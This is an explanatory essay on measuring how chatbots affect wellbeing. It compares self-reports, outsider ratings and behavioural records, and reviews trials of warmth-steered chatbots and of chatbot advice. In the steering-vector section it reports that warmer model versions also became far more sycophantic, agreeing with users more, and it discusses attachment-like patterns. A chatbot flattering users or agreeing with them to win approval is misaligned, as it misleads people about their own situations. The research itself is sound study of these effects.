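# Self-report and third-party judgment in measuring how chatbots affect wellbeing

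## Who measures wellbeing, what they measure and when

Many people now talk to chatbots about loneliness, illness, family quarrels and other private matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults who matched the census in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Whether such conversations leave people better or worse off is a question about wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.

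Researchers measure how chatbots affect wellbeing in a few ways. Self-report is anything users state about their own feelings, condition, behaviour or opinion of the chatbot. Third-party judgment is an assessment of the user, the conversation or the chatbot's reply by someone or something other than the user. Behavioural measures are records of what a person did. These measures often give different results, which matters outside research too because companies train chatbots to do well on some of them.

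In an invented but ordinary case, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister talks it over with a chatbot for half an hour and presses the thumbs-up button at the end. After a month of similar evenings, she fills in a loneliness questionnaire and gets the same score as at the start. An outsider reads the transcript of the first evening and concludes that the chatbot gave harmful advice because it encouraged her to break off contact after hearing one side of the story.

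Two of the three judgments, the thumbs-up and the questionnaire, are the woman's own, so this isn't a case of a user who likes the chatbot against an expert who doesn't. Her two self-reports don't contradict each other, since one is about an evening and the other about her life in general. The outside reader was assessing the advice, which might do harm (or turn out fine) long after the month is over. All three judgments could be accurate. A real divergence is a disagreement between two measures that are meant to assess the same thing, and here it would require the woman to call the advice sound while the reader called it unsound.

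### Sorting the measures

Before comparing two measures, it helps to ask who judges, what they judge and when. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is a useful example because it used many measures. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday, for four weeks, with versions of a chatbot that the researchers had made warmer and more companion-like or colder and more formal. After each conversation they scored the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Such scores are momentary ratings, which users give immediately after a reply or a conversation. On Fridays the participants also rated their attachment, for instance how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Before and after the month they filled in wellbeing scales, which are tested questionnaires about a person's condition that need not mention a chatbot. At the end they could choose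 to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The researchers added this behavioural measure to avoid relying on self-report alone.

| Measure | Who judges | What they judge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, likeability score | User | A reply or a conversation | At once |
| Mood rating before and after a chat | User | Own feelings | At once |
| Attachment questions | User | Own tie to the chatbot | Every week or so |
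| Wellbeing scale | User | Own condition | Weeks or months apart |
| Perceived benefit | User | The chatbot's effect on them | Usually at the end |
| Rating of a friend or relative | Someone who knows the user | The user's condition | Any time |
| Harm or quality rating | Clinician or crowd of raters | A reply or a conversation | Later, from a transcript |
| Category label | Classifier | Conversations, often in bulk | Later, from stored records |
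| Minutes of use, choosing to say goodbye | Nobody, until a researcher interprets the record | What the user did | During use or at the end |

Perceived benefit is the user's belief that the chatbot made them better off. This is a claim about cause and effect, so it goes beyond a report of how the user feels. The woman in the example knows how her month went, but she can't know how it would have gone without the chatbot. A classifier is a program, now usually a language model with written instructions, that assigns conversations to categories such as "emotional support". It processes usage logs, which are stored records of users' conversations, including when they took place and how long they lasted.

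Behavioural records are a mostly objective measure of what happened, such as how many minutes a person spent chatting. But someone still has to judge whether long sessions are good or bad for her, since they could mean that she was enjoying herself or that she couldn't stop.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Which measure comes closest to wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers have not settled that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in a way that goes beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. The standard objection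 to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without it actually happening. Many people would refuse to plug in, and desire and list theories can both explain why.

Hedonism supports measuring wellbeing with mood ratings and scales of how often a person felt good. Desire theories support measuring it by people's choices. These theories became dominant partly because economists found pleasure hard to measure but could infer preferences from choices. Life satisfaction questions also fit desire theories, at least if wellbeing is the match between a person's actual life and their ideal one, as *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) defines it. Objective list theories give the most support to third-party judgment, since an outsider can sometimes see better than the person herself whether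 she has friends or true beliefs about her sister.

The fit is loose. People can report on their own friendships, and a friend can notice that someone is miserable. Choices are also shakier evidence than they look, for a reason that Derek Parfit's addiction example brings out. Imagine a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, a desire you can always satisfy. Counting satisfied desires makes the addict's life go splendidly. Anyone who takes daily return to a chatbot as proof of benefit has to rule out something similar. (Who should have the last word on a person's wellbeing is a further argument, and a choice among the three theories does not settle it.)

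### The questionnaires

A few scales turn up again and again in chatbot studies.

The UCLA Loneliness Scale comes in several lengths. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) uses the full 20-item version, in which people rate statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" from never to often. Kirk and colleagues used an eight-item version. In one eight-item wording, printed in *The impact of loneliness and social adaptation on depressive symptoms*, people say how often they lack companionship, feel left out, feel isolated, have no one to turn to, or have people around them who are not really with them. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of a mental-health chatbot, uses a four-item version. Participants in two trials that both report "UCLA loneliness" may therefore have answered rather different questions.

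The WHO-5, which WHO (2024) republished as a free tool, has five positive statements about the last two weeks: feeling cheerful, feeling calm, feeling active, waking up rested, and having a daily life full of interesting things. Respondents rate each statement from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. Someone who answers "more than half of the time" to all five scores 60. A score below 50 is commonly treated as a sign of poor wellbeing and a reason to look further, for example for depression. The items fit the hedonist account best, as *Psychometric evidence of the WHO-5 well-being index* argues, though the one about interest in daily life fits slightly less well.

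The PHQ and GAD questionnaires come from medicine and cover symptoms. The nine PHQ items cover depression, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, trouble concentrating and thoughts of self-harm. The seven GAD items cover anxiety, including uncontrollable worry. A four-item short form takes two questions from each.

The six-item Lubben scale is also self-report, but its answers are rough counts of social contacts rather than ratings of feelings. People report how many relatives and friends they see or hear from, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help, with half the items about relatives and half about friends. People can feel lonely with many contacts or feel fine with only two friends, so Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness separately from contact with family and friends.

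The scales overlap all the same. When Kirk and colleagues analysed all 23 items of their four questionnaires together, the answers fell into two clusters. Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing went mostly into an "emotional health" cluster, and loneliness and social contact mostly into a "social health" cluster. The two correlated at 0.39. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that knowing one score tells you nothing about the other in a straight-line way.)

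None of these items mentions a chatbot. This protects the answers from the user's feelings about the product, but it also means that a score alone cannot show what caused it.

### Random assignment

To find causes, researchers randomly assign people to treatments. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average in everything, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between their averages that is too big to be luck must come from the treatment. The conclusion is always relative to what the other group did. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, researchers randomly assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play text-based word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, so the trial can show how Replika compares with another small daily activity. Fang and colleagues randomly divided 981 people among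 nine combinations of text or voice and type of topic, and all of them used ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the explanation.

Another limit of random assignment in that trial is that participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so a link between long use and loneliness could run in either direction.

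### Reliability, validity and the cost of noise

For comparing people, a measure is reliable to the extent that it ranks them consistently. If everyone takes a questionnaire twice and the order of their scores barely changes, its reliability is near 1; if the two orders are unrelated, it is near 0. *Sense of coherence, mental well-being* cites a test-retest reliability of 0.81 for the WHO-5. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022) estimated reliabilities above 0.70 for three single-question measures of loneliness, higher than such measures are reputed to have. A thumbs-up rating is also a single question, but it has only two possible answers and is probably less reliable than a long scale.

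Researchers also call an effect reliable when it shows up in study after study, but an effect can be reliable in this sense even when its measure doesn't rank people consistently. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students classic laboratory tasks three weeks apart. In one of them, people respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters it consists of. The effect was strong and about the same size in both sessions, but the estimated reliability of individual differences in it was zero, so how much of it a student showed in the first session did not predict how much they showed in the second. Similarly, a measure in a chatbot trial may be good enough to show that one version of the chatbot is worse on average but still be poor at identifying which users it harmed.

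Validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to. A classifier that marks every conversation containing the word "sad" as emotional support is perfectly reliable, because it gives identical answers every time, but it isn't valid, because it will also mark a conversation about a sad film. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* points out that there is no gold standard for checking measures of wellbeing. Researchers can still check whether different measures of the same thing agree. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* reports a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the nine-item PHQ, as one would hope for a wellbeing scale and a depression scale. This is weaker evidence of validity than it sounds, because the same person fills in both forms, often in one sitting.

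Low reliability makes measures agree less than the things they measure. The reasoning goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Treat every observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. Random errors in one measure have nothing to do with the other measure, so they leave the covariance of the two (how far they move together) as it was. But they do spread the scores out, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads. The result is smaller by a known factor:

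observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the true correlation between users' wellbeing and the quality of their conversations is 0.6, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.38. The relationship looks weaker than it is, even though nobody has lied or misjudged anything systematically, and it is harder to detect. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting a true correlation of 0.7 takes 13 people with perfect measures and 42 when both reliabilities are 0.6.

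Measurement error is a bigger problem in before-and-after comparisons. People who start a study lonely mostly end it lonely (in the trial by Fang and colleagues, starting loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88), so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences between people but keeps the errors of both surveys. If the two surveys have equally spread scores, a reliability of 0.9 each and a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the change is only 0.5. So when individual users' thumbs-ups don't correlate with their changes in loneliness, noise is the first explanation to consider.

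Random error in questionnaires can't explain every disagreement between measures. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but if someone answers two questionnaires in the same low mood, the two scores share an error, which can raise their correlation. Random error also doesn't turn a positive relationship negative or shift a group's average, except by chance in a small sample. So it would not explain a large trial in which a chatbot raised users' ratings but lowered their wellbeing scores.

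### How much disagreement is ordinary

Long before chatbots, psychologists compared people's ratings of their own wellbeing with ratings by family and friends (informants). Across 44 independent samples with 8,897 people, the average correlation between the two was 0.42, with a 99% interval from 0.39 to 0.45. Agreement is higher on life satisfaction and happiness than on positive feelings, and lowest on negative feelings. It is also higher for older people, with longer questionnaires and with several informants.

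If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 means that people's own ratings and their friends' ratings will agree on which of two randomly chosen people is happier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is low for informants who have known the person for years. Part of the gap is due to measurement noise. By Spearman's formula, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.42 if both sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.6.

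Self-reports and informant ratings agree somewhat more on loneliness. Mund and colleagues collected 282 informant ratings of 160 people, mostly from friends, and found that they correlated with self-reports at 0.61 on the 20-item UCLA scale, 0.49 on the statement "I feel lonely", and 0.51 on average across measures. Agreement seems to be higher when the informant is closer to the person. In earlier work that they cite, which used a nine-item version of the scale with people in relationships, the correlation was 0.37 with friends, 0.43 with parents and 0.66 with partners.

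People and their informants disagree mostly about how individuals rank relative to one another, and comparatively little of the disagreement comes from self-flattery. In Mund and colleagues' data, self-ratings and informant ratings had nearly the same averages on every scale but one, where people rated themselves as lonelier than their informants did. Earlier studies had found that parents and friends, though not partners, underestimated loneliness. For personality traits, *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* pools 152 samples and 33,033 people and also finds almost no average difference.

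In the loneliness data, fewer informants rated lonelier people (an average correlation of −0.23). This makes it harder to use friends and family as a check on chatbot studies, because the users researchers would most want a second opinion about are the least likely to have someone who can give it.

These figures are a reasonable benchmark for chatbot research. If users' and outsiders' ratings of the users' wellbeing correlate at 0.4, that is ordinary and needs no special explanation involving chatbots or flattery. Outsiders who see only a transcript have much less information than a sister or a flatmate, and their accuracy is a separate question.

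### Known faults of self-report

The most familiar weakness of self-report is its reliance on memory. The WHO-5 covers two weeks, and few people average fourteen days in their heads; they remember a bad day and the last couple of mornings. Answers about how long or how often someone used a chatbot also rely on memory, but a log may exist to check them.

People's current mood affects their answers about life in general. Short measures seem more susceptible to this. Mund and colleagues cite earlier research in which passing states accounted for about half of the variation in single-item loneliness scores, compared with about a quarter for a six-item scale. Asking about mood both before and after a conversation, as Kirk and colleagues did, partly addresses the problem.

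Participants may also answer to please the researcher or to avoid looking bad. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. That may be true, but they were answering the researchers who paid them £12 an hour. The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Men report less of it than women when the question contains the word "lonely", and the gap disappears or reverses when the wording avoids it, which suggests that men are embarrassed to say they are lonely. But Mund and colleagues measured people's tendency to present themselves favourably and found that its correlation with every loneliness measure was between −0.05 and 0.05. Embarrassment may distort comparisons between groups more than it distorts the ranking of individuals.

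Shifts in participants' standards are harder to catch. A participant who calls a chatbot "engaging" on the first day is comparing it with whatever she used before, but by the fourth week she may be comparing it with her first week of using it. Her score can then fall even if the conversations are as good as before. Standards can also shift the other way, as when someone gets used to seeing fewer people and stops counting it as loneliness.

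Random assignment addresses much of the error in self-reports. Forgetfulness, politeness and bad weather affect all groups about equally, so their effects mostly cancel when researchers compare averages. But bias doesn't cancel when the chatbot itself changes how people answer. Someone who has spent a month with a warm chatbot may feel that a low score would be unkind to it, while someone who had the cold version doesn't. Researchers comparing their ratings would then mistake that reluctance for a benefit of warmth.

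## Liking a chatbot and being better off weeks later

A person can find a chatbot pleasant to use (liking), feel an urge to return to it (wanting), and be better off for having used it, for instance by being less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

Enjoying a chatbot, returning to it and benefiting from it usually go together, since people mostly return to what they enjoy and much of what they enjoy does them good. But each can occur without the others. Someone might spend a funny evening making a chatbot talk like a pirate and never think of it again. Someone else might keep opening a companion app at work even though the conversations now bore him. A woman who finds her chatbot preachy and deletes it may already have taken its advice to see a doctor about a mole.

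*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a possible real case of benefit without extra liking. In this study of an exercise-coaching chatbot, a more empathetic version tended to do more for people's step counts, but it didn't consistently change their opinion of the chatbot. The researchers suspect that participants may not have noticed the difference. (Walking more is usually good for people, though a step count isn't a measure of wellbeing.)

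If hedonists are right, a pleasant conversation is a small gain in wellbeing even if it has no later effect. It is harder to tell whether people are still better off some weeks later.

When research finds that people liked a chatbot but were no better off, the conflict is mostly between two kinds of self-report, like the thumbs-up and the loneliness questionnaire from the woman who quarrelled with her sister. The problem arises when someone else treats the rating as evidence of how the person is doing.

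### Turning warmth up and down

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of liking, wanting and wellbeing so far. To find out how a chatbot's warmth affects its users, they made versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, designed to differ in warmth and as little else as possible.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer (here the 31st) to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction:

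steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the push, and a negative λ reverses it.

To find the vector, the researchers generated about 16,000 examples, each with two possible replies. In the relationship-seeking reply, the model might joke, claim to have feelings, confide in the user or show an interest in getting closer. The other reply was formal and impersonal. A training algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely. The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves normally.

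Instructing a chatbot to be friendly or formal would have been easier, but users can override such instructions by asking for different behavior. In simulated conversations, asking instructed models to be less friendly lowered their relationship-seeking by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. The same request changed the scores of strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points.

Steering didn't isolate warmth completely. As λ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. So participants with a warm chatbot probably also had one that agreed with them more, and agreement could explain some of the apparent effect of warmth.

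The researchers randomly assigned 2,026 people to one of the five settings for the month, to conversations about either emotional and personal matters or British political debates, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

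### Early ratings and later ones

After the first conversation, people who used warm versions of the chatbot (λ above 0) rated them 11 points out of 100 more engaging than people who used cold versions (λ below 0) did. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Slightly more than half of the warm chatbots' lost lead came from people getting to like the cold, formal versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. The rest came from people getting tired of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session.

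Early ratings therefore overstated later approval of warm chatbots and understated later approval of cold ones. The warm versions were still rated more engaging in the last week, but their advantage had been almost three times as large on the first day. This matters because developers often train chatbots on ratings of single conversations.

First ratings aren't always too high. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, perceived usefulness rose slightly over time whether or not the chatbot was personalised. Participants who used one of the personalised versions were at first less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, but they caught up later. A one-session test would have underrated that version.

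In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked moderately warm chatbots best, with the peak around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some of them off. When the researchers had a language model grade 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about λ = 0.27, already fairly close to the most appealing setting.

Participants also rated how helpful each conversation was, and warmth made no detectable difference to these ratings (0.22 points, with a 95% interval from −1.85 to 2.29). So people who found a warm chatbot more likeable did not generally think it was more useful. Participants rated emotional conversations about 2 points more likeable than political ones over the month, but about 4 points less helpful.

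### Wanting more of it

The main measure of wanting was the Friday question about sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress. People with warm chatbots scored 6 points higher than people with cold ones. Scores rose in all groups, by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Over the same weeks, the warm chatbots became less engaging and participants felt less understood by their chatbot.

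This sounds like the pattern in drug use and gambling, where people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, but some of the increase in sadness is probably a normal reaction to an ending. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sadder at the end of a holiday too, without being dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. They are more worried about chatbots because they found no accompanying benefit to wellbeing.

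Participants' plans to use AI companions again are better evidence of wanting. At the end of the month, people with warm chatbots were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. Talking about emotional topics increased this inclination by 7.5 points. Among people who had only one conversation, neither warmth nor topic made a detectable difference a month later. These results are about intentions, and the study did not track whether participants went on to use companion apps.

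People who began the study lonelier and with fewer social contacts found the chatbots less engaging than others did, but they were more interested in future AI companionship. Perhaps they had fewer alternatives. If so, their interest isn't evidence that they had become hooked on the chatbot, and a lonely person's demand for a companion app may reflect the rest of her life more than the app itself.

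### Saying goodbye

The findings so far all come from what participants reported. The study's one behavioural check came at the end, when participants learned that the servers would shut down and had the chance to say goodbye. They were paid the same whether they stayed to do so or finished immediately, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay.

Forty-four percent chose to give up time for a farewell. They had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't, averaging 65.6 out of 100 compared with 35.9, so the Friday answers were not just politeness towards the researchers.

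The check agrees less well with the distress ratings on which chatbots cause attachment. The distress ratings differed clearly between warm and cold chatbots, but overall the goodbyes did not differ significantly. Moderately warm chatbots got the most goodbyes, as expected if goodbyes track attachment, but people also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version. It isn't clear why. Some may have been polite or curious, or hoped that it would become warmer, but 15.8% of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

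Politeness can't easily explain everything, because people who had used a chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had used it once. (If 44% said goodbye after a month, roughly 28% would have done so after one conversation.) But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single conversation, and someone who has just spent four weeks on a study may be more willing to finish it properly. The goodbye test supports the view that the distress ratings are meaningful, but it is weak evidence that warmth in particular makes people attached.

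### Four kinds of user

Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking (the daily engagingness and likeability scores) and one for wanting (the weekly sadness score), and sorted people by whether each line went up or down. This let them check whether the people who stopped enjoying their chatbot were the same people who grew sadder to leave it, which averages can't show.

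| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rises** | 45.2% (engaged) | 13.8% (satisfied without wanting more) |
| **Liking falls** | 23.0% (possible dependency) | 18.1% (losing interest) |

The researchers treat the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency, but the sorting doesn't account for how steep the lines are. Someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while her sadness rose from 10 to 12 would be put in the same cell as someone who had come to hate the chatbot and couldn't stop using it. And because sadness jumped in the last week for many participants, 68.2% of people had a rising line for wanting.

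In the table, liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would have shown the worrying combination of falling liking and rising wanting. The actual share was 23%, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

What the trial can test properly is whether warm chatbots made that combination more common, since the researchers assigned warmth at random. They express the answer as a "number needed to harm", a figure from medicine for how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

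number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

The number was 23 for warm compared with cold chatbots, so for every 100 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about 4 more showed the pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The number was also 23 for emotional compared with political conversations. It was 11 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations compared with people who had neither, or about 9 more people in 100.

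The combined result has the strongest statistical support (p = 0.002). The result for warmth alone had a p-value of 0.025 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, so it would be borderline in a two-sided test. "Harm" is a misleading word for any of these numbers, because they are counts of people whose enjoyment fell while their sadness at stopping rose, and nobody showed that those people were worse off.

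For the same reason, "addiction" is too strong a word. The summary published with Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, from the same research institute, describes "addiction-like patterns", but the paper is more careful. Larger doses of an addictive substance usually produce stronger dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than the moderately warm one. Severe addiction also means carrying on despite harm, and the trial found little sign of harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, which also concluded that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

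### Wellbeing after a month

People rated their mood 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale right after talking with a warm chatbot than after talking with a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month.

The final questionnaires showed no such difference. Kirk and colleagues scored people on the two clusters, emotional health and social health, and measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's scores vary. Compared with cold chatbots, warm ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

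The intervals matter more than the absence of a significant effect, because a small study can easily miss a large benefit. Here the range of plausible average effects is narrow. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is 1 point, the same as one person in four moving one answer up by one step. Any average benefit of warmth to emotional health over the month was probably smaller than that. The benefit to social health could have been up to about twice that size.

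People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval from −0.11 to −0.01). The effect is tiny and could be close to zero, but it is the opposite of what one would hope for from a month of emotional support.

In both comparisons, the helpfulness ratings fit the wellbeing results better than the likeability ratings do. Participants found warm chatbots more likeable but no more helpful, and their wellbeing was no better. They found emotional conversations more likeable but less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse. Two comparisons are weak evidence, and "helpful" may mean something different in a debate about taxes than in a conversation about a divorce. Still, users may have some sense of what is good for them that likeability ratings don't capture.

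### Following a chatbot's advice

A month of chatting might do little for people because chatting isn't what helps. Perhaps the benefit comes from good advice that people act on. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this with 2,302 British adults and GPT-4o, a widely used model from OpenAI. (Several of the researchers also worked on the trial of warm and cold chatbots, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

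Most participants spent 20 minutes talking with the chatbot about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers randomly assigned about a ninth of the sample to a control group, which talked about hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back for a second survey.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice. More than 60% reported following even advice that a language model had graded as high-stakes, taking into account how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was.

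These figures are unchecked self-reports of behaviour, so faulty memory or politeness may have distorted them. People can also truthfully say they followed the advice even if it didn't change what they did. For example, a man whom the chatbot told to exercise more could count a walk he would have taken anyway.

In the control group, who had talked about their hobbies, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice, which it gave freely even in those conversations. If both groups exaggerated equally, the difference of 16 percentage points is more trustworthy than the 75.6%. But the chatbot made more suggestions to people with problems, so they had more chances to follow one.

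The researchers combined answers to ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (interval from −0.15 to −0.03). This isn't alarming, because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. By the second survey the difference was close to zero, at −0.02 (interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant led to slightly better wellbeing at the second survey than withholding it, but still no better than in the hobby group.

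Participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", and the groups again gave similar answers. So neither the wellbeing score nor users' own judgment of the advice showed a special benefit from personal advice.

Luettgau and colleagues warn against treating the link between following the advice and improving as cause and effect. People who reported following the advice had improved by 0.11 more by the second survey than people who didn't, but they were already ahead by 0.05 straight after the conversation, before they could have acted on any of it. In the hobby group, the corresponding gaps were, if anything, larger, at 0.17 and 0.13. People who are already cheering up may be readier to try things, and people who tend to give positive answers will give them to both questions.

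Bad advice doesn't seem to explain the lack of benefit. Before the trial, the researchers had doctors, counsellors, career coaches and other professionals rate thousands of sample replies for harm, and trained a small language model to imitate their ratings. It distinguished clearly safe replies from clearly harmful ones with 96% accuracy. During the trial, it checked every reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any it flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

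This is reassuring about obviously dangerous advice, but the experts often disagreed with one another, and the researchers left out the most disputed examples when they trained the grader. The hand review covered only replies the grader had flagged, so it could not catch harmful ones the grader had missed. The grader would also pass advice that is safe but useless, such as "Try to keep a regular sleep schedule."

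In the trial's one direct comparison between user and outsider, participants rated how severe their problem was, and a language model rated it from the transcript. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.35, a little lower than the typical agreement between people and their friends about wellbeing. The language model, however, had read only a 20-minute chat.

### From "no gain detected" to "no gain"

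The randomised comparisons can't show whether using a chatbot leaves people better off than not using one, because everyone in them used a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and Luettgau and colleagues compared talking about problems with talking about hobbies. If every version helped equally, or harmed equally, these comparisons would find no difference. Trials that add or take away chatbots altogether, such as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), can test the effect of using one at all.

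Kirk and colleagues come closest to such a test when they compare a month of conversations with a single one. People who talked about emotional matters for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had talked to a chatbot once (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). People who talked about politics did slightly better than the single-conversation group, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have done no damage but taken the place of something better.

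That is possible, but the comparison wasn't randomised. Both studies recruited from the same pool, but their participants could have differed in ways that adjusting for starting scores doesn't remove. Suppose the single-conversation group had a slightly worse month for unrelated reasons, which lowered its emotional health by 0.05. Political conversations would then have helped by only 0.04, and emotional ones would have done slight harm. Random assignment supports the small gap between the topics, but whether either topic helped or harmed people is much less certain.

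Averages can also hide benefits to a minority. If one person in ten gained 0.4 standard deviations from a warm chatbot and the other nine gained nothing, the average effect would be 0.04, well within the interval for emotional health. Both trials recruited from the general population, where many people aren't lonely or depressed and have little room to improve. A chatbot might do more good or more harm to a recently widowed man who talks to nobody else all day, and an average could hide either effect.

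Participants also spent little time talking to the chatbots. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes over the month, and participants in the advice trial had only 20 minutes in total. One 20-minute conversation with anyone, even a good therapist, would be unlikely to have a measurable effect on the average person's wellbeing three weeks later. Heavy users of companion apps can talk to a chatbot for more than 200 minutes in a day or two, and neither trial can show how that affects them.

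Finally, the chatbots were Llama-3.1-70B and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, both far behind the models people use now. A better model might give more useful advice, or it might be harder to stop using. Neither was designed to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app built for that purpose. Its users became slightly calmer and avoided a decline in positive feelings that the control group experienced. Those gains were very small, so even a purpose-built chatbot may not do much for the average person in six weeks.

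## Feeling helped and being helped: what comparison groups show

Someone who says "I feel lonely" is reporting a state she knows firsthand. If she says "The chatbot made me less lonely," she is reporting a perceived benefit, and whether she is right also depends on how she would have felt without the chatbot.

What she can observe is how she has changed, which includes whatever would have happened anyway:

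change since the start = effect of the chatbot + change that would have happened without it

A control group lets researchers estimate the last term for the average participant, though not for her in particular. This works even if every outcome is self-reported, because both groups answer the same questions about how they feel and nobody has to say why. A trial can therefore contradict users' beliefs about a chatbot using only what they report about themselves.

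The change that would have happened anyway is often large. People are likely to try a companion app during a bad spell, and bad spells tend to end. Suppose someone starts when she is 2 standard deviations lonelier than average, and that loneliness scores a month apart correlate at 0.8. The best guess for her score a month later is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 standard deviations above average. She would be expected to improve by 0.4 standard deviations through regression to the mean, even if the app did nothing, and it would be natural for her to credit the app.

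In a six-week trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, researchers assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges either to use the app at least two days a week during the autumn term or to join a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, probably because students make friends in the autumn. So a student who used the app could correctly say she was less lonely in November than in September, but she would be wrong to credit the app with all of the change. Loneliness fell only slightly faster with the app, by an extra 0.05 points every two weeks on a three-question scale (p = 0.04).

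At the end of the trial, the researchers asked app users about their experience, and 58% described improvements in their overall wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* treats these answers as support for the trial's main results. The support is weak because the waiting-list students had no app to comment on, and many of them might also have said they were doing better. When Luettgau and colleagues asked a control group a similar question, people who had only chatted about hobbies gave the chatbot's advice roughly as much credit as people who had brought it a problem.

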